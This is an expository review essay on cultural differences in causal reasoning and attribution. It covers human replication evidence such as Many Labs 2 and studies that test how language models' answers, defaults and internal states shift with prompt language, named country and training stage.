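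Variation within a country is harder to explain by a division between East and West. *Exploring cross-cultural variations in visual attention patterns inside and outside national borders* (2023) tracked the eye movements of 242 people from Czechia, Ghana, Taiwan and two parts of Turkey as they looked at scenes in virtual reality. The Taiwanese participants differed from the others, as the theory predicts, but people from eastern Turkey looked at the scenes more holistically than people from western Turkey.

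The theory can explain some of this, because it attributes the styles to social life, not geography. Nisbett and colleagues cite research from the 1970s in which Orthodox Jewish boys had more trouble separating an object from its background than secular Jewish boys, who in turn had more trouble than Protestant boys. They link this to the strict social rules of Orthodox communities. But if a person's way of life matters this much, "Chinese" and "American" describe it only roughly. Some psychologists also deny that the data show Japanese people to be more collectivist than Americans, which would undermine the theory's first step for Japan.

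### What Many Labs 2 tested

*Many Labs 2* (2018), the largest replication project to touch on this research, retested 28 published findings with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories, and 15 of the findings held up. Medical Xpress reports that the laboratories reliably reproduced one of these, the correspondence bias. People inferred an essay writer's beliefs from his essay, even though the situation constrained what he wrote.

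Replicating correspondence bias is not the same as replicating the cultural difference in it. The original experiment, by Yuri Miyamoto and Shinobu Kitayama, compared Americans with Japanese. When the essay gave some indication of its writer's views, both groups showed the bias equally strongly. When it gave very little, the Americans still inferred an attitude from it, but the Japanese did not. FORRT's *Cultural variation in correspondence bias*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the study as successfully replicated, but the outcome it quotes is the bias itself. Anyone who read only the title and the verdict would think the cultural difference had been replicated.

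The project looked for cultural differences in all 28 findings by comparing samples from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies with samples from elsewhere, and found little variation between them. In *Psychology's Replication Crisis Is Running Out of Excuses*, a magazine article, Miyamoto objects that this puts Mexico, Japan and South Africa into one group. The objection is strong because the theory makes a prediction about Japan, not about an average of the three countries. Brian Nosek, a psychologist who helped lead the project, agreed with her.

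Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, reanalysed the data using other measures of culture and found slightly larger differences, but not enough to change the project's conclusions substantially. They recommend that researchers on future projects work out beforehand which findings should vary between which cultures, and make sure they can detect the variation. *A Problem in Theory and More*, a preprint by the same critics, criticises both the theory and the methods behind the comparison. One of these critics, Ara Norenzayan, helped develop the theory of analytic and holistic style, so they are not neutral, but their reanalysis mostly agrees with the project. The project's result is therefore some evidence against large cultural differences in the findings it retested, but because it pools so many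 countries, it provides very little evidence about differences between China and the United States in particular.

The project did confirm one difference between Hong Kong and the United States. Participants saw a map of an invented city and marked where a rich or a poor person might live. Americans placed the rich person further north than the poor one (*d* = 1.03), while people in Hong Kong, where wealth is concentrated in the south, placed the rich person further south (*d* = 0.55). Across the whole project, people who said that the rich lived in the north of their home town also put them in the north of the invented city. They relied on what they knew from home, which is closer to Morris's account of specific knowledge than to a general style of thought.

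*Many Labs 2* did not retest Morris and Peng's fish study or Ji and colleagues' graph study. The values of *d* between 1.0 and 1.6 for the expectation of change come from one paper with about 50 to 60 students in each group, and first estimates from samples of that size often shrink in replications. The direction of the difference has more support than its size, though mostly from Ji's own group. In a later study of Chinese and Canadian children, Ji found no significant difference at age seven. By nine, the Canadians predicted more stability than the Chinese, as they also did at 11 and at university, so children apparently learn what to expect of a trend between seven and nine.

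## The same psychological tests given to language models

As they grow up, children in China and Canada develop different expectations about trends. A language model trained on both Chinese and English text could learn one set of expectations or a separate set for each language. In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) gave the same model the same psychological tasks in both languages to see whether its responses differed. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and then ERNIE 3.5, from the Chinese company Baidu.

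Four of the study's seven tasks measured how much the answers put the group before the individual. In one of these, described by Dolan (2026) in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, the model represented a person and his family or colleagues by choosing between pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees. The other three tasks came from research on analytic and holistic thinking. A critique of the study, *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs* (Sun and Wang, 2025), gives the number of items in each task.

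| Task | Items | What the model had to do | Effect of a Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 12 | Rate how far personality or circumstances caused someone's behaviour | More weight on circumstances |
| Reasoning | 4 | Judge arguments that are valid but have an implausible conclusion | More rejections |
| Expectation of change | 4 | Estimate how likely a future change is | Higher estimates |

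One reasoning item has the premises that all things made of plants are healthy and that cigarettes are made of plants, and the conclusion that cigarettes are healthy. One of the stories about change, which Ji and colleagues had given to students, is about two kindergarten children who fight and might one day become lovers.

The researchers ran each task 100 times in each language, resetting the model between runs. Zhang and Lu told Dolan that the effects were medium to large by the standards of behavioural science. Those standards suit groups of people, whose answers vary, but repeated answers from one model can vary very little. Suppose a model's ratings average 4.3 in English and 4.5 in Chinese, with a spread of 0.2. The effect size is then *d* = 1, which counts as large, although the gap is only a fifth of a point. Among people whose ratings had a spread of one point, the same gap would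 give *d* = 0.2.

Repeating a test doesn't make up for its small number of items. A hundred answers to four stories show reliably how a model responds to those four, but they are very weak evidence of how it would respond to a fifth.

The difference also appeared in advice. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI’s hidden cultural tendencies* (2025) reports that, with Chinese prompts, the models more often recommended an insurance slogan about "your family's future" over one about "your future", and that the tendencies held across different prompt formats.

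The researchers also tried cultural prompting, adding "You are an average person born and living in China" to English prompts. The answers moved close to those the models gave in Chinese. This analysis, which Lu and colleagues call exploratory, suggests that a model can produce the Chinese pattern in either language and that prompting in Chinese is one of several cues for it. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* recommends cultural prompting to companies that want to learn about Chinese customers. But a shift in the expected direction doesn't show that the answers match what those customers would say.

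### Eight models and more items

Sun and Wang gave 30 to 60 items per task to eight models, four American and four Chinese, including newer versions of GPT and ERNIE. Lu's team had not released its items or prompts, so Sun and Wang wrote their own from published scales. The differences below are Chinese minus English, averaged over all eight models.

| Task | Items | Average difference | Models with a significant difference |
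|---|---|---|---|
| Whether people and situations improve | 60 | 0.005 (scale 0 to 1) | DeepSeek and Qwen, higher in Chinese |
| Attribution | 30 stories, four ratings each | 0.023 (scale 1 to 7) | Qwen higher, GPT and ERNIE lower |
| Reasoning | 30 | 0 | None |
| Change in relationships | 30 | −0.004 (scale 1 to 7) | GPT higher, Kimi lower |

They conclude that the reported tendencies are fragile and specific to particular models and tasks. The averages support this conclusion, but an average can be near zero because opposite differences cancel out. In the three rating tasks, seven of the 24 within-model comparisons were significant at the 0.05 level, when chance alone would produce about one. Language seems to affect some models, though not in a consistent direction.

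The attribution task has a more serious problem. Sun and Wang told the models to answer as an "average Chinese person" in both languages, and Lu's team had found that a very similar instruction made English answers resemble Chinese ones. If that is right, the instruction would have removed the difference they were looking for, so both sides should expect Sun and Wang's result.

Their sample prompt also tells the model not to assume anything the story leaves out, such as cultural background or personality, and to give a neutral 4 when the story has too little detail. But attribution tasks depend on missing details. Readers told only that a man was late have to supply a cause, and the test measures which kind they supply.

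The scoring may also have hidden a difference. ERNIE's reported difference of −0.175 equals −21 points divided by 120 ratings, and 30 stories with four statements each produce 120 ratings. The other models' figures fit the same pattern, so the averages apparently combine statements about personality with statements about circumstances. If each story has two of each, a model that rates circumstances one point higher in Chinese and personality one point lower would shift as Lu's team would predict, but its average would stay the same.

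Sun and Wang also required a reason of 20 to 50 words for each rating. Cultural differences in judgment can shrink when people concentrate. Asking a model for reasons might have a similar effect, and the test would then miss a cultural default that appears in quick answers. This is a guess, since nobody ran the same items with and without reasons.

Some of the new items measure something different from the originals. Lu's team asked models to rate statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group". Sun and Wang replaced these with questions such as how likely two people in conflict are to get on better, which is closer to measuring whether a model expects change than whether it values loyalty. The original reasoning task set logic against belief, but their supplement compares factual questions with multi-step reasoning.

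Their larger set of models and items is still a real improvement, and they published their materials. But they changed the items, the instructions and the model versions all at once, so it is unclear which change explains why they found no effect. *Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the original study, declined their critique, saying it did not challenge the conclusions enough.

### Whether human scales measure anything in a model

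Sun and Wang also object to giving models these tests at all. A collectivism scale assumes that the respondent has a self and belongs to groups. When a person agrees that individuals should stick with their group through difficulties, we learn something about how they see their own obligations. A model has no group to stick with, so its agreement may only reflect which answer is common in similar text.

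Zhang and Lu told Dolan they claim only that the models' answers reflect patterns in the training text, not that models have culture as people do. The objection is also weaker for the tests of attribution and expectation of change. Those tests are about other people, and a model can give one kind of explanation for a stranger's lateness more often than another without having a self.

Memorised answers are a problem for both kinds of task. Sun and Wang point out that the training data probably includes many items from published scales, and that only the attribution task used unpublished material. The data may also include the kindergarten story together with the finding that Chinese students gave higher estimates. A model could then reproduce the finding without having any general expectation about change.

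Translation can also make test results differ between languages. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* is an audit of how seven open models rate people and AI. Two differences between those ratings appeared only in English, for the two qualities whose meaning had shifted in the Chinese wording. The Chinese phrase for "emotional perceptiveness", for example, stressed consideration for others. However, ratings of intrinsic worth also differed between the languages, even though the wording for that quality was judged equivalent.

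### Model origin crossed with prompt language

In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) separated two possible sources of a cultural pattern, the model's country of origin and the user's language. They gave eight tasks to an American and a Chinese system in English and Chinese, with 100 runs for each combination. GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 did the text tasks. Kaiping Peng, one of the researchers, had run the original fish and murder studies with Michael Morris.

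In the attribution task, a worker called Z keeps arriving late, and the model rates ten possible reasons on a scale from 1 to 7. Some reasons are about Z himself and others are about the group.

| Type of cause | Chinese prompt | English prompt | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 4.68 | 4.74 | 0.23 |
| Collective | 3.05 | 2.93 | 0.34 |

Both differences are in the same direction as in people, but they are only 0.06 and 0.12 of a point. In both languages, the models rated individual causes more than 1.6 points above collective ones. A manager would therefore get much the same ranking of causes by asking in Chinese as in English.

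ERNIE rated individual causes lower in Chinese, while GPT-4o's ratings of them showed no significant change. ERNIE also rated collective causes higher than GPT-4o did (3.17 against 2.81), as would be expected of a Chinese model if models take on their developers' culture. But it rated individual causes slightly higher too, so part of the gap may come from ERNIE's tendency to give higher ratings overall.

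The categorisation task gave the opposite result. The models chose which two of three things, such as a seagull, the sky and a dog, belong together. East Asian participants more often pair the seagull with the sky, because of their relationship, while Americans more often pair it with the dog, because both are animals. GPT-4o favoured pairing by relationship more than ERNIE did, averaging 8.10 to ERNIE's 6.04.

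Hu and colleagues report no overall effect of language here, since the averages were 7.10 in Chinese and 7.04 in English. They also report that ERNIE scored 5.30 in Chinese and 6.78 in English. Each combination had 100 runs, so GPT-4o's scores follow from the averages:

- Chinese: 2 × 7.10 − 5.30 = 8.90
- English: 2 × 7.04 − 6.78 = 7.30

GPT-4o moved about 1.6 points in the human direction when prompted in Chinese, while ERNIE moved about 1.5 points the other way. Language considerably affected both models, but averaging their results hid this.

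Hu and colleagues propose the idea of "machine culture", by which they mean regularities that arise from mixed training data and later training and that match no human culture. They do not mean that models hold beliefs or values. They reject the view that a model carries its developers' culture, and the view that it switches between cultures as a bilingual person might.

Their most striking example is a task about how often one would ideally feel various emotions. In English, ERNIE gave calm, pleasant feelings the maximum average score of 5.00 in all 100 runs, whereas people's answers vary. Hu and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback has made the assistant uniformly cheerful, which hides any cultural pattern.

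That explanation is plausible but untested, because they did not compare a model before and after such training. They also tested only one model from each country, so a difference between the two could come from the products rather than the countries. The attribution result is based on a single story about a late worker. The evidence against a simple match with human cultures is good, but "machine culture" so far names the mismatch more than it explains it.

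### Causal chains in English and Chinese

In *Under the Shadow of Babel*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined models' internal processing of cause and effect, whereas ratings show only their answers. Their dataset, BICAUSE, has 400 three-step causal chains in matching English and Chinese versions. One reads "Once toaster heats, bread toasts, then aroma spreads", and the model must give the final result of the toaster heating. A reversed version starts with the aroma and works back to the toaster.

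They measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier piece of text as it processes a new one. They scored each piece by the average share of attention it received from later pieces. If three later pieces give "toaster" shares of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, its score is 0.2. They then averaged the scores within each part of the sentence and summed those averages across the parallel attention units in a layer.

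Qwen1.5-1.8B, a small model from Alibaba, gave the most attention to the cause in Chinese chains, but gave more to later events in English ones. The researchers link this to ordinary usage, since Chinese writers usually put the cause first, while English writers often put the result first, as in "X happened, because Y". They argue that the model learned these habits and applied the Chinese one too rigidly when the order changed.

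The accuracy figures support this for the small model, but not for its larger relatives:

| Model | English, cause first | English, effect first | Chinese, cause first | Chinese, effect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 91.0% | 88.5% | 91.2% | 76.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 95.8% | 93.8% | 88.5% | 81.5% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 93.2% | 95.5% | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 96.8% | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.5% |
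| Qwen1.5-72B | 95.5% | 97.0% | 92.2% | 96.2% |

The three larger Qwen models did slightly better on reversed Chinese chains than on forward ones. Whatever habit hurt the small model no longer caused errors in the larger models.

Attention shows which pieces of text a model draws on, but not how it uses them. Two models could attend equally to "toaster" while one treats it as a cause and the other only as the subject of a sentence. To show that attention to the first event causes the errors, researchers would have to change the attention and check whether the answers change. Wang and colleagues instead compared attention patterns with accuracy across four kinds of sentence, which shows only a correlation.

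The task also can't reveal cultural disagreements about causes, because each chain states what caused what, and people in both countries accept links such as a toaster toasting bread. The study tests word order, so a model could handle both orders perfectly and still tend to blame a late worker's character. When the small model answered correctly in both languages, its internal states at the end of the chain were also very similar, which suggests it represented the events in much the same way.

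### Answers that change with the format

A cultural difference is hard to interpret if trivial changes to a question shift the answers just as much. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked five models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They varied the questions in ways that don't affect the meaning, by reversing the order of the answer options or asking for the full text of an answer instead of its number.

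With all answers converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the typical spread between countries was 0.114, or about a third of a point on a four-point question. All five models gave significantly different answers when only the format changed, and these shifts were often larger than the spread between countries. A researcher could therefore place the same model near one country or a different one, depending on the format.

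Hu's team found language effects on attribution of 0.01 and 0.02 on the same scale. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differ, but effects that small need checking in several formats before anyone relies on them. Results in Sun and Wang's first task were similarly sensitive. There, a sentence saying that people often grow and change raised estimates of improvement by 0.165, about 30 times the effect of language.

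This instability undermines claims about a model's absolute score more than claims about differences between languages. If reversing the options raises a model's score by 0.2 in both languages, the score can't reliably show how individualist the model is, but the gap between the languages doesn't change. Lu's team compared languages within the same format, so their result could be sound even though the models are unstable. It would not hold if the format affected Chinese and English answers differently, and testing for that requires using every format in both languages.

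Khan and colleagues also tested whether a model's agreement with a culture on some issues predicts its agreement on others, and found that predictions from a few issues were close to random. Prompts meant to make a model represent a particular culture produced erratic answers, even after the researchers optimised them. This casts some doubt on the success of cultural prompting in Lu's study, because a prompt can move answers in the right direction on seven tasks without producing a coherent point of view.

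### Tests on newer models

No published study seems to have repeated the attribution and expectation-of-change tasks on models released in 2026. In the nearest test, from *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas, about matters such as arranged marriage and questioning a manager. Two other models scored how individualist each reply was, from 1 to 5.

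To isolate the effect of language, he compared prompts that named the same country but were written in either English or the local language. Using the local language made Claude's advice less individualist by 0.14 points and Gemini's more individualist by 0.14. GPT-5.4 showed no significant difference. Naming the country had a larger effect than language in all three models, although the baseline for that comparison came only from the United States. The study has a single author and relies on model judges whose scores agreed only moderately. Still, the opposite shifts in Claude and Gemini resemble what Hu's team found in categorisation.

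The language of a prompt and the culture it names can also shift the same model's ratings in opposite directions. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, ChatGPT-4o rated a description of a person's depression slightly higher in English than in Chinese (68.2 versus 66.7), but also higher when the person lived in China than in the United States (68.6 versus 66.3). If writing in Chinese and mentioning China activated the same cultural frame, both should have moved the rating the same way.

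*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compared several such strategies on 600 questions in 12 languages. Their effects on the style of advice varied substantially by model, so telling a model to answer as a Chinese person is not a reliable substitute for asking in Chinese.

### One causal frame, several or none

A model with a single stable frame would favour the same causes in every language. GPT-4o came close to this in the story about the late worker, but its categorisations changed considerably with the language. A model with a separate frame for each language would shift in the same cultural direction on related tasks. But in Chinese, ERNIE moved toward the East Asian pattern when it explained lateness and away from it when it grouped seagulls with dogs.

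The evidence therefore fits many narrow habits, each tied to a model, a task and a wording, better than it fits one causal frame or several. This conclusion is tentative because it depends heavily on two models and one attribution story. A better test would give many unpublished stories to several current models, in both languages and several formats, and score personal and situational causes separately.

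People may not have a general causal frame either, if Morris is right that the human differences come from specific beliefs about individuals and groups. The mismatch between models and human cultures may come partly from expecting models to be more consistent than psychologists have found people to be.

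## Models that know a culture's assumptions but do not apply them

The psychological tests record only the answer a model gives. A model whose answer fits one culture may also have learned what people in another culture would say. If it has, a reminder of the other culture's conventions may be enough to improve its answers. A model that hasn't learned those conventions needs more training.

Vered Shwartz, who ran the survey on words for times of day, and two colleagues tested whether models apply the cultural context they infer in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*. They mostly used units of measurement, because each country has standard ones, so an answer is either right or wrong. Their dataset, CAPRI, has 4,992 short conversations in English about 172 images, with users from ten countries. In 3,672 of them, the user ends by asking for a temperature, distance,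 speed, room size or price. The model has two separate tasks, which are to name the user's country and to answer the question with a number and a unit. The answer is scored only on its unit.

In one conversation, a customer wants help with a thermometer that shows both Fahrenheit and Celsius, and the chatbot asks for his name and phone number. The conversation has two versions that differ only in his answers. He is Antoine, with the number 06 12 34 56 78, in the French version and James, with the number (302) 555-0182, in the American one. Both versions end with the customer asking what the temperature is. If the thermometer reads 40 °C, the chatbot should tell Antoine it is 40 °C and James it is 104 °F.

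A model that used what it could infer would weigh each possible country by its probability:

P(unit | conversation) = Σ P(unit | conversation, country) × P(country | conversation)

The sum runs over all countries. Suppose a model gives Antoine a 90 percent chance of being French and a 10 percent chance of being American, and correctly matches each country with its temperature unit. It should then answer in Celsius with probability 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If it names France nine times out of ten but uses Celsius only six times out of ten, it isn't combining its guess about Antoine's country with its information about units.

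The researchers tested Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. In the best model of each family, one cue raised accuracy at naming the country from near zero to around 80 percent, and two cues made it almost perfect. Accuracy on the unit started at 30 to 60 percent, because a guess from the image is often right, but it rose much more slowly, even though the prompt told the models to suit the answer to the user's cultural background.

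The gap narrowed when the user said "I am from France", except in Llama. Prompting the models to work out the user's background before answering closed the gap in the larger models, but not in the smaller ones. By a rough keyword count of the models' written reasoning, the largest Gemma model explicitly used the inferred country to choose a unit in 93 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent for the smallest.

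People do not get every unit right either. The researchers asked people who had lived in each country to take the chatbot's role. These participants chose the right unit 91 percent of the time for users from that country, but only 75 percent of the time for the American users included as a check.

Units are also easier than most background assumptions because anyone can look them up. When the researchers showed Gemini pictures of clocks and asked for the time of day, one cue changed an answer from "evening" to "night" in nine of the ten countries. Since the answer changed the same way for almost every country, the model was not adapting to any of them.

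### Knowledge that a prompt has to call up

Japanese speakers learning English often say that pumpkins are green, as most are in Japan, but answer "orange" when asked about pumpkins in America. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, describe the reverse in OpenAI's GPT-4o. It answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan.

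The researchers measured this with questions that offer a local and an American option. In one, the model chooses whether a common name "here" is George or Sergey. They asked each question in English after the sentence "I live in Russia", then in Russian with no country named, and compared how often the model chose the Russian option. They did the same for Turkish, French and Bengali. Most models chose the local option more often when the prompt named the country, by more than 10 percentage points. The average gap was 37 points for the smaller of two Llama models and 20 for the larger, and in one small model it reached 68 points for Bengali.

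Some of this gap has nothing to do with culture, because the prompt that names the country is in English and the one that does not is in the local language. A small model that reads Bengali badly would lose points on the Bengali prompt even if it had no American default. In a cleaner test, the researchers put one local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, in front of the question, and the gap shrank dramatically in every model and language.

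This is compatible with CAPRI, where a French name and phone number did not reliably produce Celsius. The question about George and Sergey is explicitly about what is common "here", so the model only has to identify where "here" is. A question about a thermometer doesn't mention places, so the model has to infer that the answer depends on the user's country. ChatGPT failed to make the same inference about the dinner guests.

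When nothing indicated the user's country, GPT-4o refused to answer 64 percent of the questions about cities and 32 percent of those about names. Veselovsky and colleagues count these refusals as failures to answer, but if a stranger on the phone asked for a common name "here", a person would also want to know where the stranger was.

Missing knowledge still explains some errors. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested models on Chinese and Spanish concepts such as *yuan*, a Chinese idea with no exact Spanish counterpart. No model averaged above 0.41 without background information, and scores rose when the prompt supplied it. They note that a model may recite Spanish table manners correctly and still fail to predict what a Chinese guest would find awkward about them. The higher scores do not show whether the models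 had lacked the relevant knowledge or had failed to apply it, since an explanation in the prompt could fix either problem.

### The layers where a stated norm takes over

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers, the model's internal state, for every piece of the text. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, looked for the layers at which cultural information reaches the answer. They wrote 9,261 scenarios from published profiles of 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present. According to the profile for Indonesia, people do not open gifts at once, so good advice there is to set the present aside.

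The table gives the percentage of freely written answers that matched the documented norm, as scored by two other models.

| What the prompt adds to the scenario | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| The country | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| The country and its norm | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| The country and the opposite norm | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |

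Arif and colleagues also let the models choose between two options, such as opening the present and setting it aside. With only the country named, the models chose correctly 75.6, 83.7 and 87.3 percent of the time. Arif and colleagues conclude that models choose the right behaviour far more often than they produce it. But a model that guesses gets half of these questions right. If it knows the answer to a share *k* of them and guesses the rest, its accuracy is

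*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so *k* = 2*a* − 1

This gives 51, 67 and 75 percent for the three models, close to the 58, 63 and 75 percent they scored when writing freely. Lucky guesses may therefore explain most of the difference.

The opposite norm provides better evidence that models have knowledge they don't use. The models often gave the right advice for Indonesia when the prompt named only the country, but abandoned it when the prompt claimed that Indonesians open gifts immediately. To find out where in the model the false claim took effect, Arif and colleagues prevented the model from using it when processing later text, a few layers at a time. Blocking the claim at every layer raised Llama's share of matching answers from 18 to 58 percent, almost exactly its share without the claim. Blocking it only in layers 12 to 15 of Llama's 32 produced 73 percent of that effect. In Gemma, layers 18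 to 23 of 48 accounted for 86 percent. Blocking it in later layers did not help.

The knowledge about Indonesia was therefore still in the network, but the false claim overrode it about halfway through. True norms entered at the same layers, so the models did little to check a claim against what they had learned. After further training on examples with false norms, 85 to 93 percent of answers matched despite the false claim, even for countries not in the training examples. The experiment does not explain the thermometer case, in which nobody told the model anything false, but it does show that a model can store knowledge about a country without using it to answer.

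Arif and colleagues also compared each model's internal state just before it answered, with and without a country in the prompt. Naming the United States changed the state least in all three models, so a model's default state, with no country given, is close to its state for an American scenario. The more a country's name changed the state, the more it improved the answers.

### Which countries models choose to discuss

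Researchers can find out which training stage produces such a default by comparing a base model, which has only been pretrained, with the assistant built from it. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) made this comparison in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, as part of a study in 24 languages. They wrote 1,320 questions about culture, such as which foods people eat daily, without naming a place, and told the model to choose a place itself. They asked eight commercial and open models every question in every language, and no model gave a usable answer every time.

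Between 43 percent (Command-R) and 78 percent (GPT-4o-mini) of answers were about a country where the language of the question is official. When the models chose other countries, they chose Japan and the United States most often, followed by India, China and France. In English, models mentioned Japan about 27 times per 100 questions, while all the countries with English as an official language together reached only 31 percent.

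Across all languages, Japan had 13,261 mentions and the United States 9,518. This comparison is a little unfair because the count leaves out a language's own countries, so it excludes mentions of the United States in English and of Japan in Japanese. Japan leads in Spanish and Arabic, but the United States leads in Korean, Persian and Swahili.

The preference for Japan is consistent with the American default that Arif and colleagues found, because which country a model discusses is separate from what it assumes about a birthday party when no country is specified. Similarly, an American travel writer who picks Japan for an article on festivals still writes from an American perspective.

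To compare training stages, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues measured how evenly each model spread its answers over countries. If a share *p*ᵢ of the mentions goes to country *i* out of *n*, the usual measure of evenness, normalised entropy, is

*H* = −(Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ) / ln *n*

The measure equals 1 when every country gets the same share of mentions, and 0.68 when Japan gets 70 percent and three other countries get 10 percent each. The Olmo family allowed the most detailed comparison because its developers also release the version trained on example answers but not yet on ratings.

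| Model | Base | After example answers | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

Most of the drop in evenness occurred during training on example answers. Among eight models from other developers, evenness fell in seven and rose from 0.70 to 0.71 in Gemma-2-9b. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from this training, not from pretraining.

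The data do not fully support that conclusion. The finished assistants usually mentioned more countries than the base models did, but their answers were more concentrated on a few. Tuning could produce this without any example about Japan, by making a model's most likely answers even more likely. If a base model names Japan twice as often as Brazil and tuning squares that ratio, the assistant will name Japan four times as often. The ranking of the countries would then come from pretraining, and tuning would only widen the gaps between them. The base models also had to complete a sentence rather than answer a question, and this comparison used only English.

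*Location Not Found* (2026) made the comparison another way, by first showing both kinds of model three worked examples, such as 2 + 2 and the planet closest to the Sun, whose answers are the same everywhere. The examples teach a base model to answer briefly without hinting at any country.

Pretraining affects how many countries the models mention. The more text a language has in Common Crawl, the more countries the models mentioned when answering in it (a rank correlation of 0.84). In Assamese, 83 percent of answers were about the language's own country.

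The language of a prompt can also matter more than a model's origin. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) tested which country's institutions models take for granted. Chinese models assumed China's in 51 percent of their answers to questions in Chinese but only 3 percent of their answers to questions in English. When the prompt required all seven models to choose one country's framework, they chose the American one in 74.5 percent of their answers to questions in English.

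Questionnaires may exaggerate how uniform the default is. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) found that models from the United States, Europe, China and Saudi Arabia all gave answers close to those of Western populations, whatever languages their developers had trained them for. The paper attributes this more to the test, which was ten questions in English, than to the training data. Arif's result came from scenarios rather than a values questionnaire, but these were also in English, so neither study shows what the same models assume in Arabic.

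CAPRI also found no single national default. With no cues at all, the largest Qwen model guessed that 94 percent of users were American, yet the models mostly answered in metric units, which Americans rarely use. Prices did follow American usage, and Gemini gave all of them in dollars. In a large sample of web text, "USD" appears about twice as often as the other currencies in the test combined. The models seem to form a separate default for each kind of question, depending partly on what people write about it.

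### Causes in the language itself

How well a model handles a culture depends on more than the amount of text about it. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On the Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, tested models on sentences with a blank for a name or other cultural item, using more than 58,000 items from Arab and Western culture. The models handled Western items better than Arab ones, but the gap was smaller in English than in Arabic. A lack of knowledge about Arab culture alone would not explain why the gap was smaller in English.

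Part of the trouble is that many Arabic names are also ordinary words. *Jamila* is a woman's name and also means "beautiful", and Arabic has no capital letters to show which is meant. Naous and Xu found that models working in Arabic had difficulty with names that have several meanings and appear very often in the training text. The models had similar difficulty with words that Arabic shares with other languages in the same script, such as Persian.

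The way models divide text makes this worse. Before training, a program builds a vocabulary of frequent strings, and the model treats each string as one unit. A frequent word like *jamila* becomes a single unit that represents both the woman's name and the adjective. Naous and Xu found that larger Arabic vocabularies increased the problem. More Arabic text would therefore not necessarily help, because the most frequent names can also have the most competing uses.

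### English inside the network

A model may also answer a question in one language by way of another. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) examined Llama 2, an early open model trained mostly on English. They converted the internal state at each layer into a word, as though that state came from the last layer. When the model translated the French *fleur* into Chinese, the most likely word in the middle layers was the English "flower", and the Chinese word became the most likely only near the last layer.

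The middle layers may work with concepts that belong to no language, and "flower" may be only the nearest label when a researcher converts their state into a word. Alternatively, the concepts may be English ones that the model reuses for every language. Wendler and colleagues preferred a version of the first interpretation, in which the concepts are abstract but lie closer to English than to other languages.

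Later experiments support both views. In *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2025), Dumas, Wendler and colleagues averaged a model's internal states for the same concept across several languages and inserted the average while the model was translating. The translations improved, which would be unlikely if each language had its own concepts. Schut, Gal and Farquhar found support for the other view in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025). They pushed models toward a topic by adding numbers to their internal states, and this worked better when the numbers were calculated from English text, even if the model was reading and writing another language.

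Words like "flower" don't help us choose between the two readings, because they translate easily, but the pumpkin example is more informative. GPT-4o evidently links the English and Japanese words to something shared, and when nobody mentions a country, it gives the pumpkin the colour English speakers expect. But it can also supply the Japanese colour, so it isn't limited to the English concept. In terms of Minsky's schemas, all languages may share the same slots, with default values that come mostly from English. This is a conjecture about one example, and nobody has examined GPT-4o's internal states for pumpkins.

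Veselovsky and colleagues found something compatible with it in Gemma2-9b. They recorded the model's internal states at one layer for prompts that localised the answer and for matching prompts that did not, and subtracted one average from the other:

*v* = (average state with localisation) − (average state without)

Adding a multiple of *v* to the state while the model was answering moved its answers toward the local culture, even when the prompt named no country. A *v* calculated from questions about names also worked for questions about cities, and across languages. The paper also reports preliminary evidence for a single *v* that moves a model toward whichever culture goes with the language of the prompt. If that result holds, the model has a general way of shifting away from its default culture, which a question in Bengali or Turkish often fails to trigger.

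### How well cultural prompting works

Users can name a culture in the prompt, even though they cannot access a model's internal states. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) tested the effect of naming a country with a 24-question survey that places a country on six scales, such as individualism and tolerance of uncertainty. They gave it to eight models 50 times for each of six countries and 50 times with no country named. The distance between a model and a country is the sum of their differences on the six scales, so a distance of 90 means an average difference of 15 points per scale.

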